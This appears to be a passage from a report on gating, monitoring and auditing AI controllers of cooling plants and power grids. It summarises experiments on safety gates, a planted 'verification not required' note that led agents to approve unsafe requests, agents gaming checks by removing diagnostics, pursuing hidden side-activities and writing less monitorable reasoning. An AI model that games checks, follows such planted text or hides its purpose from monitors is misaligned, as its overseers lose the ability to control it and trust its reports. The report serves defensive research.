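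CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces an entry from NIST's catalog of security controls, lists three conditions for a "reference monitor", the part of a computer system that enforces its access rules. NIST's glossary entry *general reference monitor concept* extends the idea to any mechanism that enforces a constraint, so the conditions also apply to a gate in a plant.

1. Every action passes through it. A gate on the control network doesn't cover a command that arrives through the chiller vendor's remote connection. The gate also has to work every time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the decision module and safety controller run correctly in every control cycle, so a crash in the operating system beneath them can remove it.
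2. The AI can't alter it. An agent that can edit the gate's rules has no gate. *S3A* describes a version of Simplex that moves the decision module and safety controller to a separate chip, away from the complex controller.
3. It is small enough for engineers to analyze and test completely. A range check meets this condition easily, and a simulation of a whole plant may not. A language model that judges another model's actions doesn't meet it at all.

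The third condition is easier to meet with several gates than with one. Schneider shows that monitors running together enforce all their policies at once, so engineers can write a small gate for each rule and verify each gate separately. This works when the gates only block actions. If they also substitute actions, the action one gate substitutes may break another gate's rule.

None of these three conditions requires the gate's information to be accurate, so a gate can meet them all and still approve a dangerous command because a sensor is wrong.

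### TwinGridShield

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) builds a gate for language-model agents that propose actions on a power grid. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so its commands can reach the grid only through the gate. Each proposal goes through five steps.

1. The agent proposes one action in a fixed format. It can change a generator's output, open a line, cut off a share of the demand at one point, or do nothing.
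2. The gate checks the format: whether the named equipment exists, whether the numbers are in range and whether any field is missing.
3. The gate applies the action to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates the resulting power flows. It uses a DC power flow, a simplified linear model that leaves out voltage.
4. It checks the result. The grid must stay connected, lines and generators must stay within their ratings, and the demand cut off must not exceed set budgets.
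5. If everything passes, the gate releases the command. Otherwise it does nothing to the grid and sends the list of broken rules to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

The whole rule fits on one line:

$$G(x,a) = \mathbf{1}[\text{schema}(a)] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat f(x,a) \in S]$$

Here x is the state of the grid, a is the proposed action, f̂ is the model's prediction of the next state, and S is the set of acceptable states. Each bracketed term is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not, so G is 1 only when both conditions hold. For example, suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 60 MW, carry 50 MW each. A command to open one line has a valid format, but the other line would then carry 100 MW, so the gate blocks the command.

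Rafy tested the gate on a standard grid model with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 branches (lines and transformers), and assigned the branch ratings for the experiment. A random source, rather than a language model, supplied the proposals in 1,000 trials. In half the trials it imitated an agent under attack and chose an unsafe action with a probability of 84%. In the rest, the probability was 6%. The attacked trials produced 421 unsafe proposals. A format check alone let all of them through, and a filter for suspicious wording let through 210. TwinGridShield let none through, blocked no safe action, and typically took 0.18 milliseconds.

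As Rafy acknowledges, the zero tests only the code, because the same model labeled actions as unsafe and then checked them. A second experiment, in which the gate had wrong information about the grid, is much more useful.

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions approved when demand readings were off by up to this much | Unsafe actions approved when real line ratings were this much lower than the gate's |
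|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in the demand readings partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low, but the rating errors all made the grid look stronger than it was. An operator who suspected this could have the gate use only 80% of each listed rating, but the gate would then refuse some safe actions where the listed rating was correct.

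In an emergency, the release rule can block an action that would help. Suppose a line is 20% over its rating and the agent proposes cutting demand, which would reduce the overload to 5%. The gate refuses because the resulting state is still outside S. Handing the problem to a person is reasonable if there is time. Rafy also lists several things the test leaves out, including voltage, cascading failures, outdated maps of the network and sequences of several actions. The gate enforces limits but doesn't determine whether the operator's objective is legitimate.

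### When the gate shares the agent's evidence

Xia studied gates whose information is wrong in the same way as the agent's. If both rely on the same faulty information about the grid, the gate will tend to approve whatever the agent proposes, so its approval adds very little assurance.

The experiments used a simulated local grid with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations. Each request was to let some of the installations export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. Voltages had to stay within 5% of nominal. Xia scored the gate against a "true" grid that was hidden from it, and gave it only the measurements and records an operator would have. The 1,654 cases were deliberately hard, since every request would leave the voltage close to the upper limit.

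With accurate data, an ordinary gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. With falsified readings that passed the usual tests for bad data, it approved 95% of unsafe requests. Tightening the limit with a 1% safety margin reduced that to 22%, but the gate then refused every safe request even when the data was accurate.

Xia's alternative takes readings from up to four customers' electricity meters, which reach the operator through a separate channel. It chooses meters where the action should have the largest effect, and applies a simple rule to each:

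$$y_j + \Delta\hat v_j \le V_{\max}$$

y is the voltage at meter j, Δv̂ is the predicted rise, and V_max is the limit, 1.05 times nominal. Suppose the shared estimate puts a house at 1.025 and the request would add 0.02. The ordinary gate calculates 1.045 and approves. If the house's own meter reads 1.035, the independent gate calculates 1.055 and refuses. A request that passes then faces a second check, in which the gate applies a quarter or half of it and compares the actual change in voltage with the prediction.

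This gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under the same attack and refused 22% of safe ones. When Xia tailored the false data to the new gate, it approved 20% of unsafe requests in a fresh set of cases. That is far lower than 95%, but still too high for an operator to rely on the gate alone against a capable attacker.

The independent readings were valuable mainly because they could override everything else. When Xia fed the same four readings into the software that estimates the grid's state, the false data largely outweighed them. At comparable settings, that version approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the direct check approved 8%.

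A gate with a separate meter may still share the rest of the system's errors if it relies on the same records. Local grids have three phases, and the operator's records show which phase each solar installation and meter is on. In one set of cases, a record listed the wrong phase, though nobody had tampered with anything. The ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate 12%. Reading the meter couldn't fully correct the error because the independent gate used the same records to interpret the reading.

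For a cooling plant, this means the gate should have its own thermometer, calibrated separately from the AI's. At the Trane site where two sensors differed by 2°F, a gate that read only the AI's sensor would have approved the AI's choice even if that sensor was the wrong one. The process industry usually gives safety systems their own sensors.

Some independent evidence, such as on-demand meter readings, takes minutes to collect, so Xia suggests saving the readings for requests that the model predicts will end near a limit. But the prediction is based on the evidence that is in doubt, so an operator should also check a random sample of the other requests.

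Xia then put language-model agents in charge of the requests. With no gate in place, three Claude models used their tools for reading the independent meters in 89–100% of episodes. A simple script that trusted the shared estimate carried out every unsafe request under attack. The agents faced 174 such requests and caused no violations. But when the data included a note that verification wasn't required, Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading the wrong meters. Opus 5.5 approved none. The independent gate would have blocked all three.

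In a final study, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check compulsory didn't reduce their violations, because nearly all the remaining ones were actions the gate had wrongly approved. Compulsory checking did stop all 72 violations by a script that never consulted the gate. An operator can't know in advance whether the next model will consult the gate voluntarily, and compulsory checking reduced the share of safely releasable power that the two Claude models released by only two to five percentage points.

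### Eight months of access control

The longest production record for a gate on language-model agents comes from cloud computing. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft that governs more than 20 agents working on network equipment across hundreds of data centers. It checks five things about each request: whether the agent has access to the platform, to the tool, and to the specific function of the tool, whether the values in the request are acceptable, and whether the circumstances allow it. The last check can, for example, limit an action to active incidents and to no more than ten devices. The agent also can't exceed the permissions of the person it is working for.

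Malik and colleagues report no unauthorized changes to systems over eight months. The gate blocked all 47 detected attempts by agents to gain more privileges. It took 3.2 milliseconds on average to decide, but more than 8.1 milliseconds for the slowest 1% of decisions. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which is one or two a day at 450 operations a day.

The count of zero depends heavily on what "unauthorized" means. These agents can't change the core platform or the network devices. When an agent decides that a device needs fixing, it hands the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have reviewed and tested. Together, the agents and playbooks completed 1,474 playbook runs. If an agent started an approved playbook on a healthy router, the written policy might permit it, and the change would then count as authorized. In Kanchi's terms, the figure covers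 actions outside the agents' permission, but not permitted actions outside their assignment. It also excludes reads, so it wouldn't count an agent looking through records it didn't need.

Malik and colleagues don't describe a separate count of changes on the devices. If the zero comes from the gate's own records, it would miss any change that reached a device by another route. Even so, the record is good evidence that a gate can run for months at this scale without interfering with much legitimate work. It is also a good argument for playbooks, which limit an agent to a short list of options that people have already examined.

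The gate was needed in practice because the agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, often after hallucinating capabilities. The paper acknowledges that its rules for acceptable values match text patterns, so they can't capture every restriction on what a request means.

### Human approval

A person can also be a gate. In Malik and colleagues' system, an agent can pause for human review, and some production changes need approval from several people through a process that agents can't start. Both checks need someone to be available. Even the agents' ordinary work requires the person they act for to have an active session, which is a problem when something breaks at night.

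People are not very reliable gates. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take a required safety action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may fall to one in a hundred. These figures are for operators responding to plant hazards, not for people approving an AI's proposals. But if an agent proposed ten bad actions a year, an approver who missed one in ten would let through about one. The real miss rate could be much worse, because an alarm alerts the operator to a problem, while an approver has to spot one bad proposal among thousands of good ones.

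Reviewing every action is also a considerable workload. An AI that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, which would take a person almost five hours to review at one minute each. For safety alarms, HSE cites guidance that plants should state the workload they expect of operators and verify that operators can handle it. A mandate that relies on human approval should likewise set a maximum number of approvals per hour and require occasional test proposals that the approver should refuse.

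Some actions must happen too quickly for a human to approve them. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called for a pull-up, and the instructor radioed three times from another aircraft. These warnings were correct, but they depended on somebody being able to respond. An automatic system then leveled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case, the software was the gate and a person was the primary controller.

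Human approval works better for slow, infrequent decisions, such as widening a limit or taking a chiller out of service. The approver also needs independent evidence, since a person who sees only the agent's summary is in the same position as Xia's ordinary gate. A person also knows things that no one has written into the rules. For example, a supervisor who knows that the trading desk has sold a demand reduction can ask why the setpoint has just gone up. But the supervisor sees the same command as the software does, and an agent's explanation of its actions may be unreliable.

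### Which parts of a mandate a gate can hold

| Part of the mandate | Can a gate hold it? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and actions | Yes | No other route to the equipment |
| Limits on commands | Yes | Correct numbers in the rules |
| Limits on plant conditions | Partly | An accurate model, independent sensors and a fallback that acts in time |
| Resources | Access to them, but not what the AI does with them | Separate control of data, machines, credentials and money |
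| Authority | Yes, for changes to the rules | The AI can't edit the rules or approve its own requests |
| Expiry | Yes | A clock and a version check outside the AI's control |
| Purpose | No | |

An operator can improve the gate with better engineering for most of the items in the table. Google's cooling system, for example, checked each action in the cloud and again at the data center, so a mistake in one set of rules wouldn't necessarily reach the plant. But better engineering wouldn't enable the gate to detect purpose. Even with perfect sensors and a perfect model, it would approve the 48°F setpoint whether the setpoint was meant to save energy or to serve the trade.

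A gate can help with some side-activities that are problems of evidence, even if they look like problems of purpose. For example, a gate that measured severity itself could have refused the false reports that got past both defenses in Kanchi's experiments.

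## How far can monitoring detect side-activities?

A gate checks actions one at a time, before they happen. A monitor can compare thousands of readings over hours or months, so it can detect things that no single command would reveal, such as a machine that runs all night with no job assigned to it. Most side-activities leave a trace in the plant, on the network, in computing and power use, or in the agent's actions or reasoning. But the trace may be smaller than the ordinary variation around it, so a monitor sensitive enough to detect it would also raise false alarms.

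### Rare events and false alarms

A controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. Suppose a monitor checks each one, raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary decisions and detects 90% of improper ones. It will raise about 105 false alarms a year. If the controller makes one improper decision in that year, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+105} \approx 0.85\%$$

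One plant can cope with two alarms a week, but the person who checks them may stop looking carefully after finding nothing wrong a hundred times in a row. Caldwell and colleagues cite research on security warnings, which found that people click through most of the warnings they see.

Side-activities that last for more than one decision are much easier to detect. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only after flagging two decisions in a row as suspicious. If false flags are independent of each other, two in a row will occur about once in ten years. The monitor will still detect 81% of side-activities that last for two decisions, and almost all of those that last all night, but it will never detect one that takes only a single decision. In practice, false flags often come in runs, because a drifting sensor produces one after another, so the improvement would be smaller.

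### Plant behavior

The best-developed monitors for plants check readings against physical relations. Water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level:

$$A\,\Delta L = (Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t$$

A is the tank's floor area, ΔL is the change in level, the Qs are the flows in and out, and Δt is the time between readings. If a tank with a floor area of 2 square meters takes in 60 liters a minute and lets out 30, its level should rise by 15 millimeters a minute. If the level sensor shows a fall, a sensor is wrong, the tank is leaking, or someone has falsified a reading. Other rules link equipment to flows. For example, when a pump is running, the flow meter after it should show roughly the pump's normal flow.

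Researchers often test such rules on SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant in Singapore that purifies five gallons of water a minute in six stages. Its operators recorded 51 sensors and actuators during seven days of normal operation and four days of staged attacks. Engineers wrote the early rules from the plant's design. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes a balance rule for each tank. The rule averages the gap between the predicted and measured levels over several readings, so that noise in a single reading doesn't trigger an alarm.

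Software can now find the rules in plant records. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, extracted them from attack-free data. For each rule, they found the value that 99.9% of the gaps between prediction and reading normally stay below, and counted a violation when a gap exceeded 1.5 times that value. They counted an attack as detected if more than 1% of the readings during it broke at least one rule. WADI, the other testbed in the table, is a water-distribution network.

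| Testbed and rules | Attacks detected | Share of attack readings in those attacks | Normal readings that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 5 rules | 12 of 35 | 10% | 0.21% |
| SWaT, 9 rules | 20 of 35 | 82% | 0.36% |
| WADI, 7 rules | 3 of 14 | 20% | 0.14% |

The nine-rule result somewhat overstates how well the rules detect attacks. The team loosened its criteria for accepting rules after the first five had missed a ten-hour attack that drained water between stages, so it chose the new settings knowing the test. Nijsse and colleagues cite an earlier audit by Cho and colleagues, which found that automatically extracted rules flagged 13 to 16 of 36 SWaT attacks. A fair estimate is therefore that these rules detect a third to a half of attacks.

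Much of the shortfall comes from missing meters. WADI doesn't measure its consumers' demand, so the software found no reliable tank balance. On a third testbed, with a boiler and a steam turbine, it found only three weak rules, which rejected nothing. Better rules can recover some of the loss. *INVARLLM* (2024) describes a system that uses a language model to help extract rules and then tests them statistically. One flow rule failed the test until the researchers added the flows from connected pipes.

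Nijsse and colleagues built their rules to screen batches of training data, which is easier than raising live alarms. At one reading every five seconds, a 0.36% violation rate would produce about 62 false violations a day. A live monitor would have to wait for several violations close together before alerting anyone.

A data center could check heat in the same way. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and the cooling water carries most of it away. A loop that carries 680 gallons a minute and warms by 10°F removes about 1,000 kW. If the electricity meters on the servers it cools show 800 kW, one of the instruments is wrong or something unrecorded is using power. The check is coarse, since an error of 0.2°F in the temperature difference changes the result by 20 kW. But the heat is measured with different instruments from the electricity, so the check could expose a false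 report of a building's load.

Physical checks can show whether readings are consistent with each other, but not whether the AI had a good reason for its actions. Most of the SWaT attacks imitate an intruder who falsifies readings or switches equipment. In one, the level reading fell by a millimeter a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. An AI that raises the chilled-water setpoint to serve an electricity trade doesn't falsify anything, so the readings remain consistent. The SWaT detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well monitoring would detect this kind of side-activity, and a balance rule can't detect it at all.

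### How scoring methods inflate results

Published scores on SWaT are often much higher than these counts suggest. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.98 for five learned detectors. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, with recall, the share of abnormal readings that the detector flags:

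$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Nijsse and colleagues also trained an autoencoder as a detector, which scored 0.77, compared with 0.93 for the autoencoder in the other paper. The two papers used different sets of sensors, which could explain part of the gap, but how researchers count detections can change scores by more than this gap.

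The most criticized way of counting is point adjustment, which credits a detector with every reading in an attack if it flags at least one of them. Suppose a record has 10,000 readings, including ten attacks of 100 readings each, and a detector flags 5% of all readings at random. It flags about 50 of the 1,000 attack readings and 450 normal ones, for an F1 of 0.07. But it has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one reading in any given attack. With point adjustment, it gets credit for about 994 attack readings and its F1 rises to 0.81, although it can't distinguish attack readings from normal ones.

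*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reproduced an earlier result in which random scores reached an F1 of 0.89 this way. Requiring the detector to flag a minimum share of each attack cut that to 0.28 or less. Lyu then tested the metrics that have replaced point adjustment, on six collections of data that don't include SWaT. A single random run did not easily score well on any of them. But researchers often report the best of several runs. When Lyu took the best of three random runs, one popular metric scored it within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the data series in the largest collection. Metrics based on precision and recall were much less prone to this. Lyu recommends that researchers report single runs, or at least state how many they tried.

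Point adjustment doesn't always matter this much. In *SRLR* (2025), which covers attacks on a power grid's frequency control, point adjustment raised some detectors' scores by less than 0.02. Some newer work on SWaT, such as *PhaseNet++* (2026), doesn't use it. *PhaseNet++* sets its alarm threshold at a level that 1% of normal validation windows exceed. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but on a controller that decides every five minutes, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean more than 1,000 false alarms a year.

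SWaT's ten-hour attack also distorts scores because it accounts for about 7,200 readings (one every five seconds), roughly two-thirds of all the attack readings that Nijsse and colleagues used. A detector that found this attack, missed the other 34 and raised no false alarms would have an F1 of about 0.79, slightly higher than their autoencoder's. An operator buying a monitor should ask how many separate events it detected, and which ones.

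An overall score can also hide damage to the detector. When Nijsse and colleagues included recordings of certain attacks in the training data as if they were normal, the detector's recall on those attacks fell by an average of 11.7 percentage points, but its overall F1 didn't fall. The same thing could happen by accident in a plant if an engineer trains a monitor on last winter's records and the AI was already doing something improper then. The monitor would treat that activity as normal. Records from before the AI took over are a safer baseline, though they will also make some of the AI's legitimate improvements look abnormal.

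### Network traffic

A side-activity that needs the outside world has to use the network. The alarm in the ROME case came from a firewall, and firewall monitoring is much simpler for a cooling AI than for a programming agent, because the cooling AI may need to reach only a sensor database, three chiller controllers and a clock. The operator can list those connections and treat any other as a violation, without statistical analysis.

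The traffic also provides a second record of the plant. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) reconstructs plant values from the messages between industrial devices. In two of its four attack scenarios, the supervisory records look normal while the control-level records contain the abnormal values. A monitor that read only the supervisory database would miss these attacks, but comparing the two sets of records would reveal them. The researchers constructed the attacks from recordings of normal operation, so the tests present simpler conditions than a live network with faulty devices and missing messages.

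Experience with human intruders suggests that companies often watch these networks poorly. Nijsse and colleagues cite figures from the security firm Dragos showing that ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days inside industrial networks in 2025. An agent that misused a connection might go unnoticed for as long at a site with no list of permitted connections.

Network monitoring has two main blind spots. If messages are encrypted, the monitor can record who communicated, when and how much, but not what they sent. An agent that reads tenants' job schedules from a permitted database for an improper reason would look much like one that reads them to predict heat. Monitoring can also miss a job that runs entirely on the AI's own machine, because the job may send nothing over the network.

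### Computing and power use

Computation always uses electricity, so in principle a power meter can detect a job that sends nothing over the network. In practice, this depends on where the meter is. If a site draws 30 MW and its main meter is accurate to 0.5%, the meter can't distinguish a change of 150 kW from its own error. If one accelerator (a chip for AI computing) draws 1 kW, about 150 accelerators could do unauthorized work without the meter detecting it.

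Suppose the site has 750 racks that draw 40 kW each, and every rack has its own meter with the same 0.5% accuracy. Each meter's error is at most 0.2 kW, so a single extra accelerator is detectable.

| Meter on | Normal draw | Error at 0.5% | Accelerators within the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole site | 30,000 kW | 150 kW | 150 |
| One rack | 40 kW | 0.2 kW | Less than one |

Rack meters can also make the site total more accurate. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error of the sum is about 0.2 × √750, or 5.5 kW. But if all 750 meters came from one badly calibrated batch and read low by 0.5%, the errors would add up to 150 kW again. The main meter is therefore worth keeping as a check on the sum.

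These figures are a best case because they assume the operator knows how much power each rack should be drawing. Tenants' jobs start and stop all day, so a rack's power can change by far more than 0.2 kW for legitimate reasons. The monitor therefore has to compare meter readings with the job scheduler's records. A rack that draws 10 kW above its idle level with no job scheduled is worth inspecting, but an extra kilowatt on a busy rack could have many causes.

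Patterns in power use give some information about the type of work. Training a large model usually keeps many accelerators busy together, and their power rises and falls in step. The power used to answer users' requests tends to follow demand through the day, while cryptocurrency mining draws a steady load. Hardware counters, which record how heavily a job uses a chip's arithmetic units and memory, can help separate jobs with similar power curves without exposing tenants' data. Software can learn to classify jobs from these signals, but an operator would need to test it on the site's own machines and mix of jobs before relying on its error rate.

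Even a perfect classifier would identify only the type of job. An authorized training run and an unauthorized one can have the same power curve and counter readings, so telling them apart requires the record of who ordered the job. Monitoring a cooling AI is much simpler because it has one machine with one program to run. A mining job on that machine would not show up on the site's main meter, but a meter on the machine's outlet and a list of its running programs would probably reveal it within minutes.

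### The agent's actions

The most direct evidence of a tool-using agent's side-activities is the list of its tool calls, which shows the files it opened, the commands it ran and the messages it sent. Operators increasingly have another language model review these calls. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell and colleagues tested this kind of review on 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs of the *ScopeBench* tasks, which tempt security-testing agents to act outside their permitted scope. Professional security testers judged 7.7% of the calls to be violations.

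The team then had eight language models judge the calls, with five different amounts of context. The best judge, GLM-5.2, reached an F1 of 0.66. Agreement among the experts corresponds to an F1 of 0.78, so part of the remaining error reflects disagreement about where the boundary was. Judges that saw only a general policy and the proposed call, without the user's request, detected almost no violations. A monitor for a plant agent would likewise need the current work order, since starting chiller 2 is improper only on the night of its maintenance.

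A judge with a score of 0.66 would raise mostly false alarms in ordinary operation, where violations are much rarer. If its precision and recall were both 0.66, it would have detected about 249 of the 377 violations and wrongly flagged about 128 of the 4,520 proper calls, or 2.8%. If a plant agent made 105,120 calls a year and one in 10,000 was a violation, the same judge would detect about seven of the ten or eleven violations and raise nearly 3,000 false alarms, about eight a day. Only about one alarm in 400 would be genuine. A judge might make fewer mistakes on routine plant work than on security testing, but the operator would have to measure that.

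Some side-activities look like success in the action log. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent has permission to edit the configuration, so it could get the job to complete by removing the diagnostic that shows something is physically wrong. DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action not be its only approver and auditor. In a plant, this means an agent shouldn't control which sensors the monitor reads, where the alarm thresholds are set, or which records the operator keeps for review.

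### Written reasoning and internal activity

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is the only record discussed so far that can directly reveal an action's purpose. If an agent wrote that it was raising the setpoint to 48°F to deliver the electricity trade, a monitor could distinguish that command from an identical one meant to save energy, which it couldn't do from meters or network logs.

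However, while a written admission is good grounds for investigating, reasoning that mentions only energy savings is weak evidence that the agent had no other aim. Anthropic's investigation of its models' intrusions had already shown that a model's statements can be a poor guide to what it believed.

Researchers expect models' written reasoning to become less informative. *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used 25 expert interviews and other evidence to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. AISI has since tested new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

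AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning contains when testers ask them to. In simulated tests, a monitor that saw only the models' actions missed more of the recent models' violations than of earlier models'. The testers had told the models to attempt these things, so the results are evidence of what the models can do, not of how often they do it in normal use. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

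OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with better basic training are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI acknowledges that both abilities are imperfect measures of how well a monitor would work, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. An operator who relies on reading an agent's reasoning should therefore retest the monitor whenever the model changes.

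The main alternative is to examine the calculations inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain completely how models work internally. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Tools that translate internal activity into text have made good progress, and Anthropic already runs some monitors based on them, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

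A plant's operator may not be able to use these tools. Reading a model's internal activity requires access to the model, and a company that rents a closed model usually receives only its text. The company would have to rely on the developer's monitors, and the developer doesn't know the plant's current conditions, such as which chiller is under maintenance. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers has the access but would need to build or buy the tools.

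### Why a narrow interface makes monitoring easier

Monitoring works best where normal behavior is easy to describe. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that anomaly detection suits industrial plants because their normal behavior is repetitive and correlated, and records of it are easier to collect than examples of attacks. A fixed-interface controller shares these advantages. One with 12 outputs produces about 1.3 million numbers a year, which a laptop can store and search. An agent that can write any program has no comparable record of normal behavior, because its next legitimate task may be unlike anything it has done before.

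A narrow interface also lets the operator replace statistical alarms with fixed lists of what is allowed. If the controller's machine may run one program and contact five addresses, anything else is a violation. False alarms then come mainly from mistakes in the list, such as a maintenance visit that nobody entered. If false alarms fell to one per million decisions, the monitor from the first example would raise one about every ten years. With one real event a year, about 90% of its alarms would be genuine, compared with less than 1% before.

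These advantages shrink as the AI's mandate widens. As long as a cooling AI has no authority over computing jobs, any job it starts is a side-activity, and a simple rule can detect it. If its owner later lets it move jobs to cooler hours, starting a job becomes part of its normal work. Detecting side-activities then requires information about each job's purpose, to tell which jobs serve the mandate.

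## What can an audit or a regulator establish?

An auditor can spend weeks on a single evening's decisions, whereas a monitor has to raise an alarm while the AI is still running. But an auditor can only use records that somebody kept, and a regulator usually relies on an auditor's findings or the operator's own reports. With good records, both auditors and regulators can establish whether the AI stayed within its limits. It is much harder to establish how often the AI will break a limit in future, or what purpose its actions served.

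### The records an auditor needs

Suppose a server room overheated at 6 p.m. on July 14, an hour after the cooling AI raised the chilled-water setpoint to 48°F. An auditor needs six things to reconstruct what happened.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The mandate in force at 5 p.m. | Was 48°F within the AI's limits at the time? |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the gate's rules | Which software made the decision, and had anyone approved it? |
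| Everything the AI read | Did it have the right temperatures? |
| The proposed action and the executed action | Did the gate or an operator change the command? |
| Approvals, with names and times | Who allowed the action, and what evidence did they have? |
| A copy of the log that the AI can't alter | Is the other evidence still in its original form? |

It is easy to forget to log the proposals. If the log contains only executed commands, an AI could try to start chiller 2 every night for a year, be blocked by the gate each time, and none of the attempts would be recorded.

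The AI also needs its own account. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that logs identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. If the AI sends its commands through the shift supervisor's account, an auditor can't tell which of the two made a change.

An auditor can repeat a fixed-interface controller's decision. Anyone with the saved networks, the 50 sensor readings and the random seed can rerun the controller and check that it produces the same 12 values. A year of readings and outputs comes to about 6.5 million numbers, which fit on a laptop. Keeping the networks takes more discipline, because a controller that engineers retrain every day, like the one in the Trane experiments, has 365 versions a year.

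Rerunning a language-model agent proves much less. Developers usually add some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to a different action, and the company that hosts the model may have replaced it since the original run. The auditor therefore needs the original text of the agent's instructions, every tool result and every command. The auditor can use this text to establish what the agent read and did, but the agent's written reasons may be unreliable.

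### Hash chains

Someone with access to the log could edit it after an incident. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a number of fixed size, called its hash, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find a different record with the same hash. In a chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

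Here r_i is the new entry, h_{i−1} is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two together.

In a toy version, each hash is the last two digits of the new setpoint plus 7 times the previous hash, with an initial hash of 0. The log contains three setpoints, and someone later changes the second from 46 to 47°F.

| Entry | Original setpoint | Original hash | Setpoint after the edit | Hash after the edit |
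|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 46 | 54 | 47 | 55 |
| 3 | 48 | 26 | 48 | 33 |

The final hash changes from 26 to 33, although nobody touched the third entry. An auditor who wrote down 26 at the time would know that someone had altered the log. With only 100 possible hashes, a cheat could easily find other edits that still give a final hash of 26. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

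The auditor needs its own copy of the latest hash, because anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash to produce a consistent chain. The operator should therefore send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as the auditor or the regulator, perhaps every hour. Nobody can then change the earlier entries undetected, but the current hour's entries can still be altered until the next hash is sent.

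A hash chain doesn't establish that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The chain will preserve a wrong temperature from a sensor that reads 2°F too low, or a false label from an agent that marks a command "energy saving" when the command was serving an electricity trade.

The log may also be incomplete, because an AI that writes its own log can leave out a command without invalidating the chain. To find the omission, the auditor needs a second record that the AI doesn't write. For example, if the AI's log lists 288 commands for one day and the chillers' controllers recorded 291, either the AI left out three commands or three reached the chillers by another route.

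Contracts between utilities and data centers are well suited to this kind of check. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of articles from the trade publication, describes software from Emerald AI that reduces a data center's power use when a utility asks. The two sides agree in advance on the largest reduction, the minimum notice, how often reductions may occur, and how long they may last. The software then reports whether the data center complied. The utility can compare that report with its own meter readings, although these can't show which computing jobs the software slowed.

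### How much does a clean record prove?

Many audits will find no violations, and the value of that result depends on how long the AI ran. Let p be the chance of a violation in one trial, such as one hour of operation. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

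$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system runs for n hours without a violation, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its violation rate at about 3/n per hour. Yokogawa's 35-day test of an AI on a distillation column lasted 840 hours. If the AI broke no limit in that time, the bound is 3/840, or one violation per 280 hours. A controller that breaks a limit 31 times a year would still have about a 5% chance of completing the test without breaking one.

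| Clean operation | Rate it can't exclude | Events per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours (35 days) | One per 280 hours | 31 |
| 2,000 hours (83 days) | One per 667 hours | 13 |
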